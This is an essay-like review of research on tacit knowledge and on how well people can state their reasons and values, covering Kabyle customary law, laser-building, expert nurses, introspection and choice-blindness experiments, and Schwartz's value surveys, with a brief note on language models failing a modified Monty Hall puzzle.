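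Kabyle customary law shows how badly a written code can represent what people consider important. Kabyles considered theft at night or from a house worse than theft by day in a distant field. Yet one village's code mentioned these distinctions only in a rule that set the same fine for stealing a mule, an ox or a cow, whatever the time and place. Someone who read only that rule would conclude that the time of day never mattered. Bourdieu still thinks the villagers' sense of justice could be put into words. He suggests that a few stated principles, with laws for combining them, could reproduce every judgement in Kabyle customary law.

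Children acquired much of this practical sense through posture and manners. A Kabyle man learned to walk at a steady pace and look people in the eye, and a woman learned to stoop slightly and watch the ground. Bourdieu writes that an instruction as trivial as "stand up straight" can instil a whole view of the world, which people then find hard to question because nobody put it to them in words. Rousse quotes this passage to show that care is embodied in manners. But a woman who learned to lower her gaze was also learning her rank, so manners can train people in submission as well as in concern for others. Bourdieu also says that principles learned in this way cannot be made explicit. That claim is too strong, since he has just described several of them.

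Bourdieu distrusted what people told him about their own practice. They left out whatever went without saying, and with a stranger they also left out names and particular cases. They focused on striking moves, such as a marriage between cousins, and described them in terms of rules. He called their skill "learned ignorance", meaning practical knowledge that does not include knowledge of its own principles.

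Bourdieu thought observers distort what they write down. When he asked about the farming year, some people said it began in the middle of August, others at the start of September, and others on the first day of ploughing. The same person might give one period two names in a single conversation. Bourdieu could combine the answers into one calendar, but he insisted that this calendar existed only on paper. A researcher who turns interviews into a list of someone's values may likewise remove inconsistencies that never troubled the person, because she never needed all her answers at once.

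### Written instructions for a laser

The usual slogan for tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His first example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was a face, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). People can pick out a familiar face from a million others without being able to say how. A witness can still communicate a face to the police by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a set of drawings. So how much people can tell depends partly on the means they have for telling it, although the witness still has to judge which drawing matches her memory.

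In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. The physicists had access to published papers and circuit diagrams, but Collins reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody he studied had built a working laser from written sources alone. Physicists also failed when they learned from a go-between who had never built one. Those who succeeded had generally spent a lot of time with someone who had built one, and even that did not always work.

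Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a detail missing from the diagrams of a laser. The laser needed a heavy capacitor about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the diagrams would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the laser would fail. The successful group hung it upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, so the lead did little to slow the sudden pulse of current. A visitor could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later worked out the reason, and after that anyone could write it down.

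Collins could tell who had the skill by whether their laser fired, without relying on an expert's judgment. This makes his evidence stronger than most evidence about tact. But it does not show that anything the visitors learned was impossible to put into words. They could also ask questions, and a few more sentences in the published papers might have made some of the visits unnecessary.

Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by why it stays unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of relations between people, for example when one is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other needs to hear. The position of the capacitor is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balancing on a bicycle, but no rider can work through the equations fast enough to stay up. Collective tacit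 knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, so people have to live in the community to acquire it and keep it up to date. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because drivers in different cities treat cyclists differently.

A host who seats shy guests beside easy talkers, but has never thought to mention it, has relational tacit knowledge. He could explain it to his brother in a minute. But knowing whether these friends can still joke about illness this year is collective knowledge, and anything he wrote down about it would soon be out of date. Computational researchers have measured a related link between the number of people judging and the size of the articulability gap.

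### Physicists, goats and language models

Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor, which argued that their detectors could not work. They recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that scientists learn what not to read through long face-to-face contact with other experts. Yet the physicists gave Collins plenty of reasons. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. They could not have given a threshold, such as how many of these citations were too many.

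Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack this kind of judgement because they learn from written text and have no access to conversations within expert groups. To test what models do when they have no written discussion to draw on, they altered a well-known puzzle. A game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The presenter, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Someone who wants the car should switch, because the first choice misses the car two times in three. In the new version, survivors play the game after an apocalypse. They might well prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol, in which case they should stay with the first box.

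In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall puzzle that mentioned an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching, and none suggested that anyone might want the goat. Of the 14 people who answered the same question, Collins and Thorne discarded two who gave no reasons and two who disputed the original puzzle. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat might be worth more. Even if none of the four discarded respondents had thought of it, ten out of 14 is far more than none out of 20. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the people had just had the standard puzzle explained to them, and the mention of an apocalypse may have prompted them to look for a twist.

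Collins and Thorne expected models to solve this puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it. They would attribute that success to the new text, not to better reasoning. Either could explain the success, so a fair test would need a steady supply of puzzles that nobody has written about.

Budding takes the opposite view in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, in which tacit knowledge consists of rules that a system represents only implicitly but that affect its behaviour. A model could have tacit knowledge in that sense and still lack Collins's collective kind, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

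### Nurses who knew before they could explain

Between 1978 and 1981, Patricia Benner interviewed 21 pairs of nurses, each made up of a new graduate and the experienced nurse who supervised her. She and her colleagues also interviewed or observed 51 other experienced nurses. In *From Novice to Expert* (1984) she sorted the nurses' accounts by the five-stage model of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The brothers had based the model on chess players, Air Force pilots, and army tank drivers and commanders, as Benner, in *Using the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, explains. The stages run as follows:

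1. A novice follows rules that take no account of the situation, such as measuring every patient's fluid intake.
2. An advanced beginner has seen enough cases to recognise features that recur, such as how a patient looks when ready to learn to care for a wound.
3. A competent nurse, usually after two or three years in the same job, plans her work and decides deliberately what matters most.
4. A proficient nurse sees the situation as a whole and notices when the normal picture is missing.
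5. An expert goes straight to the problem without working through a list of unlikely alternatives.

A psychiatric nurse told Benner that when she said to a doctor that a patient was psychotic, she could not always justify it, but she was never wrong. She described one patient she thought was extremely angry, though the doctor thought he or she was psychotic. The doctor proposed a personality test to decide who was right, and the nurse answered that she would be right whatever it showed. The test supported her, and her approach to the patient worked well.

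This story is good evidence that a nurse can reach a sound judgement before she can defend it, but it doesn't show that she was always right. She chose the story, and she told it after she knew how it turned out. Nurses in studies like Benner's tend to describe incidents that stand out in their memory, and a hunch that came to nothing is easy to forget. Nobody counted how often experienced nurses were just as sure but mistaken.

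Both Dreyfus brothers were consultants on Benner's research, so her evidence is not independent of their theory either. She and her colleagues later studied 105 intensive-care nurses in eight hospitals, collecting stories in group interviews and closely observing some of the nurses at work (*From beginner to expert*, 1992). Observation made the evidence less dependent on the nurses' memories, but the researchers again set out to develop the Dreyfus model, so they were not really testing it against a rival.

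Gobet and Chassy, in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, find evidence both for and against Benner's account, and propose a theory that ties perception more closely to conscious problem-solving. Even UAMS Health's summary of her stages, *Benners Stages of Clinical Competence* (2023), says that experts need strong analytic ability in new situations. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), a paper on medical training, goes further and treats knowing when to stop and analyse as a critical part of expertise. This fits poorly with the view that absorbed coping is the model of the best performance.

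Nurses can sometimes explain a judgement they couldn't explain at first, if someone asks in the right way. In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some of the signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital could teach that list to new nurses.

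### Gilligan on care and principle

The American psychologist Carol Gilligan thought researchers could also miss care by asking for the wrong kind of statement. Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked moral development by the reasons people gave when discussing invented dilemmas. He based his stages on a study of boys and put reasoning from universal principles at the top. Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) drew on several sets of interviews, including one with 29 women who were deciding whether to have an abortion.

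Carol Gilligan's best-known comparison is between two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, who discussed one of Kohlberg's dilemmas. In it, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life, and the chemist refuses to lower the price. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy said that he shouldn't steal it, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She reasoned that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to look after her, so the couple should talk it over and find some other way to get the money. The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy became less sure of herself. Kohlberg's scheme ranked her moral reasoning below Jake's.

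Gilligan argued that Jake had solved a conflict between rights, while Amy was trying to keep everyone's relationships intact. The scheme had no good way to score Amy's approach. Gilligan's criticism applies to any questionnaire that collects only principles, because someone who thinks mainly about particular people may give answers that look confused. But Amy was also stating what mattered, calmly and about strangers. The interview therefore shows that a list of principles can leave out concerns that people can express, but not what Amy would have noticed or done if someone in her own family had been ill.

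Gilligan associated the voice of care mainly with women but denied that it belonged only to them. Later reviews found much smaller differences. Lawrence Walker concluded in 1984 that males and females scored much the same on Kohlberg's measure. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the results of many studies and found that women used more care reasoning than men by 0.28 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average woman would score higher than about 61 per cent of men, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Men used slightly more justice reasoning, and most of the individual studies found no significant difference. Gilligan's distinction between two ways of thinking about a moral problem does not depend on the sex difference and has held up better.

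### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed about intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in quick judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can observe are reliably connected to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

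Someone who picks individual shares fails the first condition, because prices are too irregular to learn from. The nurses who spotted infections in newborn babies probably met both conditions. Infections develop in similar ways from one baby to the next, and laboratory results soon showed whether the nurses were right. The psychiatric nurse's position was weaker, because doctors may disagree for weeks about whether a patient is psychotic, and a test rarely settles the question.

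Caring for people usually meets the conditions for learning some judgements but not others. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman uses the example of psychotherapists, who see at once how a patient reacts to what they say and so can learn which words and tone will calm someone's anger. They have much less chance to learn which kind of treatment suits which patient, because the results come late and have many causes. Similarly, over a hundred dinners the host can learn which remarks will make a guest brighten, but he rarely finds out whether she went home wishing that someone had asked what was wrong.

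The feedback also has to come from people who may hide what they feel, as Ruth did. Patients who depend on a nurse for pain relief have more reason than Ruth to be agreeable, so the nurse may go on believing that her manner comforts them when it doesn't.

Prompt and honest feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. A Kabyle man who answered an insult soon learned from village talk whether he had done it well. He could become very good at judging what his neighbours admired without learning whether revenge was good. Kahneman and Klein's conditions work best where events show who was right, as when a burning floor collapses or holds. A father who picks up his daughter whenever she cries sees the crying stop within a minute. It may take years to see whether he has helped her learn to comfort herself, and by then he and her mother may disagree about whether she needed that.

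## Experiments on what happens when people state their reasons

A father who picks up his crying daughter can say why he does it, but nobody can check his answer by repeating the evening with one detail changed. In an experiment, researchers can change a detail, ask people why they chose as they did, and compare their answers with what affected their choices.

### Stockings, detergents and a call for help

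Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known demonstration, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

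In another study, 81 male students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Those who had seen that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising them doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers, saying instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. But for some pairs, many more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

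Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a study closer to the host's situation, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure are less likely to help if others can hear it too. Latané and Darley asked participants about this "every way we knew how", but participants kept denying that the other people had affected them. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that bystanders reduce helping, though less so in dangerous emergencies. A person can therefore sincerely say that she helps anyone in need, yet help less often when others are present. As Nisbett and Wilson noted, she may also have a motive to deny their influence, because it is an embarrassing reason for not helping.

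Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by asking themselves what usually causes such a choice. For example, a man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have worked this out from why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most disliked weren't there. If so, his explanation may well be correct, but a stranger could have given most of it from the same general knowledge.

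Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. Five facts differed between versions of the file, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people guessed these effects without reading the file.

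For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For likeability, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and for sympathy and flexibility it was only slightly above zero. The outsiders did about as badly on those traits. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common beliefs, which happen to be accurate about judging intelligence.

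### Whether the shoppers were wrong about themselves

The shoppers may have described their choices better than Nisbett and Wilson believed. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks suggest that the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical pairs, this rule leads to the last one. Position then matters only because it determines the order of inspection, and a shopper who answers "quality" is correctly reporting what she was comparing. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that woman.

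Nisbett and Wilson had considered a similar explanation, that shoppers might hold off choosing until they had seen everything. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs this way, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. Even if it is right, the shoppers still had a false belief, because the pair they chose was no better than the others. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers on related grounds, arguing that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might know how she decided without knowing what caused her to think that way.

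In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. In the applicant study, the effect of the spilled coffee was the difference between the average ratings given by women who read about it and by women who didn't. Each woman read only one version, so she could not observe that difference. Smith and Miller also criticised the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the applicant study, they found clear evidence that the women had access to their own mental processes. The published correlations are weak evidence anyway, because each compares averages for only five facts. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance. The low correlations for likeability, sympathy and flexibility are therefore compatible with a fair amount of self-knowledge.

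Other critics questioned the comparison with outside observers. According to *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and their own results could reflect participants' ideas about what the experimenter wanted. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people explained their own choices better than observers could.

Nisbett and Wilson had admitted some of these problems. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they proved no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also accepted that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Their examples show that people can be confidently mistaken about why they chose something a few seconds earlier, but not how often this happens, because of how Nisbett and Wilson picked the situations.

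### Jams, posters and what is easy to say

Timothy Wilson went on to study whether giving reasons changes the choice itself. In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. Then everyone rated the jams. The ratings correlated 0.55 with the experts' rankings among students who had not analysed the jams, but only 0.11, close to no agreement, among those who had. In a second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with other students' evaluations of the courses.

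Disagreeing with experts is not necessarily a mistake, since a student who likes runny jam loses nothing by preferring it. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore looked at whether people were happy with what they chose. In the experiment, 43 female students saw five posters: a Monet painting, a Van Gogh painting, a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two photographs of cats with cheerful captions. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after the experimenter told them they would not have to hand in these notes. At the end, the experimenter surprised each student by letting her take a poster home, and she chose it while nobody was watching.

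Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The other eight in the second group took a humorous poster. About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter telephoned the students and asked, among other things, whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and the lowest price they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were, on average, roughly half a standard deviation less satisfied.

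Wilson and colleagues explain both results by what is easy to say. A person's first reaction to a painting combines many features, and some of them are hard to name. When she has to explain it, she mentions what comes to mind readily and sounds like a reason, such as the colours or the dull subject of a haystack. She then adopts the opinion that these reasons imply. A made-up case with two jams shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose that flavour normally makes up 80 per cent of a student's liking and texture 20 per cent:

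Jam A (flavour 8, texture 3): 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0
Jam B (flavour 5, texture 8): 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6

She prefers jam A, but "lumpy" is easier to write down than whatever makes the flavour good, so after giving reasons she may weigh texture and flavour equally. Jam A then scores 5.5 and jam B 6.5.

The students' notes about the posters support this account. The students gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although students who did not write reasons rarely liked these posters. The opinions implied by a student's notes correlated 0.93 with her ratings a few minutes later. Students who had taken more art courses seemed to change their ratings less, perhaps because they could put into words what they liked about a Monet, but the sample was too small to establish this.

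Students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons. This fits the account less well. If students regretted their choices because their original taste returned, those who gave reasons and took a painting should have been content. The numbers are small, so the difference may be chance, but writing reasons might also have reduced their enjoyment in some other way.

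The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Ben Newell and David Shanks, criticises the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have written about the features they remembered. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Students may also have matched their ratings to their notes to look consistent. The extract mentions no direct replication of the jam study, and the poster study was also small.

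Related research on memory has replicated better. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Of those who described it, 38 per cent later picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64 per cent of the others. In 2014 more than twenty laboratories repeated a version of this experiment and found a gap of about 16 percentage points. People who describe a face and people who give reasons for liking something both seem to rely afterwards on what they managed to say, though the two tasks are different.

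### Swapped photographs and a reversed survey

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants a photograph, and they explained their choice while looking at it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had rejected.

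Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps as they happened. Including people who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Participants who didn't notice a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. This is better evidence of invented reasons than the stocking study, because the earrings cannot have been why he chose her. The explanations of swapped choices were about as detailed and confident as those of real ones.

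Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. Their group found it again with jams and teas in a supermarket, and other researchers found it in financial decisions. In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, however, an interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had made a choice before they explained it. These participants noticed the swap in 80 per cent of cases, far more often than those without such help. Detailed interviewing had similarly helped the nurses in newborn intensive care.

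Attractiveness is a matter of taste, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people to mark on a scale how far they agreed with statements about general moral principles or current controversies. Two of the statements were on a slip of paper that came away when the participant turned the page, revealing the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that it can be permissible to risk harming innocent people now appeared to have agreed that it cannot. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked.

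These participants may still have had moral views. Some of the statements were abstract and differed from their opposites by a single word, and a person can usually find something to say for either side of such a question. Participants also had little reason to suspect a trick, so someone who found his own mark beside an opinion could reasonably assume that he had meant it. But many participants could not confirm their original answers two minutes later, so treating the marks on a questionnaire as a person's settled values assumes too much.

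Explaining an answer they never gave can also change people's views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of 140 people's answers to political questions. Participants caught only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also argued for them. The same pattern appeared with another 232 people. These participants had been misled about their own opinions, unlike someone who freely explains what she thinks. Still, the results suggest that arguing for a conclusion makes people more attached to it, wherever it came from.

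### Judgements that people could not defend

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied people who seemed to have no reasons, whereas people in the choice blindness experiments had too many. In 2000 he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy wrote up interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story used in the interviews, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who are both at college, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

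Most students said that Julie and Mark had done wrong. When they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them about the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, he pointed out that the two had felt closer. Many students dropped one reason after another and finally said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. They found it much easier to defend their views on whether Heinz should steal the drug to save his wife. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. The study became famous, although it was never published in a journal.

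Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) argued in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that many of the students probably had reasons, which the interviewer had ruled out. The story says that no harm came of it, but when the researchers asked, many participants doubted that the siblings would be unharmed. Others thought it wrong to break a serious moral norm whether or not anyone suffers, which is also a reason, though not one Haidt would accept. The researchers set aside everyone with such a reason, questioned the few who remained, and counted one participant in 53 as truly dumbfounded.

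The philosopher Daniel Jacobson also argued in the students' favour that Julie and Mark took a serious risk and were lucky. A man who plays Russian roulette and survives has still been reckless. So a student who dropped her objection about harm when the interviewer told her that all had gone well may have conceded more than she needed to.

Royzman's method may err in the other direction, because a person who ticks a box beside "this could have harmed them" may never have thought of harm until she saw the box. In *Reasons or Rationalizations*, Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) therefore excluded only people who had both mentioned a reason in their own words and endorsed it when asked. By that standard, a number of participants still admitted that they had no reason. Few people applied the reason about harm consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding seems to exist, but how common it is depends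 heavily on what counts as having a reason.

Someone who can't defend a judgement may still be right. Huck Finn was right to protect Jim but could give no reason for it, so an interviewer could easily have dumbfounded him. Having reasons also doesn't show that they produced the judgement. A student might have felt disgust first and only then doubted that the siblings would be unharmed.

### Fair tests of awareness

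Newell and Shanks object that psychologists often infer that something influenced a decision unconsciously because people did not report it, even though people may fail to report things they knew. They propose that a good test should be reliable, meaning free of outside pressures such as a wish to please the experimenter, and relevant, meaning that it asks about information the person used in deciding. It should also ask during the decision or straight afterwards, and give the person the same cues she had when she decided. In their view, the stocking study fails on relevance because it asked about position and not about comparing one pair with the next.

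In one study of experts, 13 stockbrokers judged shares and then said how much weight they had given to each kind of information. Their stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights that researchers calculated from the brokers' judgements. This may not show poor self-knowledge, because the brokers had to sum up a long series of decisions in a few numbers at the end.

Doctors did better when they only had to recognise their own habits. They decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Researchers calculated how much each fact had counted in each doctor's decisions and drew a bar chart for each doctor. Ten months later, they showed every doctor 12 charts and asked which three were most like their own practice. Doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent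 expected from guessing. Perhaps the host could also recognise an accurate account of his dinners that he could not have written himself.

Better questions do not remove the gap entirely. Newell and Shanks report that in two similar studies, weights calculated from people's past judgements predicted their new judgements better than the weights they stated did, in nearly every case. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures have weakened the evidence for unconscious influence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the remaining evidence. They argue that, given how the mind is organised, people can probably process information without being able to report doing so.

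The jam study does not show that people should stop deliberating. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that people choose better among complicated options after a distraction than after conscious thought. In one of his experiments, 60 per cent of people who had been solving anagrams chose the best of four cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought about the choice. According to The MIT Press Reader, many other researchers could not reproduce the effect, and a study with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction.

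### From single choices to lasting care

These experiments mostly test how well people explain a choice, which is narrower than describing what they care about. Nisbett and Wilson's partygoer may be wrong about why he enjoyed himself, but he still knows that he did. The host may likewise be wrong about why he changed the subject. Perhaps he was bored with the story himself, but "I value kindness" can still be true of him. The moral survey comes closer to testing descriptions of values, and many people held their answers loosely. Most of them had probably not thought much about the statements before the survey.

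The evidence is less favourable to using stated reasons for prediction and guidance. Wilson and colleagues note that the attitudes people express just after analysing their reasons predict their later behaviour poorly. How well general values predict behaviour is a separate question, which researchers study with questionnaires. A friend who relied on a student's notes to buy her a poster might well have chosen one of a cat. Watching which posters the student kept looking at would have been a better guide.

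The experiments count most directly against the hope that people can say what they care about without changing it. People who gave reasons chose different posters from those who didn't, and people who argued for opinions they had never held moved towards them. Charles Taylor claims that putting a feeling into words partly shapes it. That seems right in these cases, although the students who took home the humorous posters seem to have been led away from what they liked.

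Unlike liking a poster or a jam, caring about a person lasts for years and includes fear and hope on that person's behalf. A man may invent reasons for having married his wife, but he will notice if another woman is put in her place. He also knows her far better than the students knew the posters, and Wilson's results suggest that such knowledge may protect people from being misled by the reasons they give.

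A few studies of dating couples come closer to testing what people care about over time. In 1980 Clive Seligman, Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna worded a questionnaire so that some people would think about what they gained from their relationship, such as other people's approval. Those people then reported less love for their partners and thought marriage less likely. In 1984 Wilson and colleagues asked some members of dating couples to list reasons for how their relationship was going. These people's reported happiness then predicted whether the couple would still be together months later less well than it did for people who weren't asked for reasons. Wilson and Dolores Kraft later had students analyse their relationships on four separate occasions and found about as much change in attitude as after a single analysis. Some students became happier with the relationship and others less happy.

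The studies were small, and the couples were young. The results show that stating reasons can change what people say about someone they love, but do not show that it changes how they treat that person when he is ill. The poster study gives some reason to think the care itself would survive, because the students' original taste apparently returned within weeks. But that recovery would come too late for someone who had already ended a relationship because her list of reasons seemed inadequate.

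There is even less evidence about vocations. Wilson and Schooler's students chose courses for a term, not careers. In both the jam and the poster studies, the control group wrote about why they had chosen their main subject, and in the poster study they also described their career plans. The researchers used this as a filler task to avoid affecting opinions of the jams or posters. Afterwards they measured how much the students liked the jams and posters, but not how they felt about their subjects.

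## Surveys of stated values and what people do

A woman who can't say why she chose a poster may still know what matters to her in general. Survey researchers ask people what they value, then check whether those who say they value something behave differently from those who don't.

### Schwartz's ten values

Much of this research uses a theory by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He lists ten, which fall into four groups:

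- Concern for others: benevolence (the welfare of people one often sees) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).
- Keeping things as they are: conformity (holding back impulses that might upset others or break social rules), tradition and security.
- Getting ahead: power and achievement.
- Openness to change: self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and stimulation. Hedonism, or pleasure for oneself, falls between this group and the previous one.

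Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, since a person striving for success may neglect someone who needs help. Samples from 67 nations support this arrangement. Researchers can also use the circle to predict a pattern of results across the values. For example, religiosity usually has its strongest link with tradition and its weakest or most negative with hedonism, and the link declines step by step from one to the other in both directions round the circle.

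The host's kindness looks like benevolence, but it could also be conformity. Schwartz notes that both values lead people to cooperate, and that people acting on conformity do so to avoid bad consequences for themselves. A host who changed the subject because he dreaded an awkward scene would have acted on conformity.

Schwartz's first questionnaire listed abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth", and people rated how important each was to them. Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that this format assumes people have already put their values into words. His later questionnaires describe other people, and respondents say how much each person is like them. One item reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents only have to recognise their values, as the doctors did when they picked out charts of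 their own prescribing habits.

Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Suppose two women both give helping others 5 out of 6. The first averages 5.2 overall and the second 3.5, so their centred scores for helping are −0.2 and +1.5. Helping is a high priority only for the second woman. Priorities matter because most actions serve some values and work against others. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition but work against pleasure or independence.

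Centring also removes the effect of habitually ticking high numbers. But the first woman may care a great deal about many things, and her centred scores would not show that.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with common behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

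The weak link between benevolence and behaviour is a problem for the host example, because benevolence is the value closest to his. *Values and Behavior* suggests that social norms partly hide the connection. If everyone expects a host to rescue an awkward moment, hosts who don't much value kindness will do it too. What hosts do then shows little about their values, even if everyone answered the questionnaire accurately.

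Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, reviewed earlier studies of moral values and specific acts and found that the significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in behaviour that goes with the variation in values, which for 0.3 is 9 per cent. If 100 people scored above the middle for a value, about 50 of them would also be above the middle for the behaviour if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3 and bell-shaped scores, about 60 would be.

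Van den Berg and colleagues also ran three studies in the Netherlands. Among 2,320 people, those who gave more weight to care and fairness were not detectably more likely to volunteer and did not spend detectably more hours on informal care. Among 1,396 people asked about the Covid lockdown of spring 2020, four general moral values together explained at most 2.7 per cent of the variation in how well people followed the rules, beyond what age, sex and education explained.

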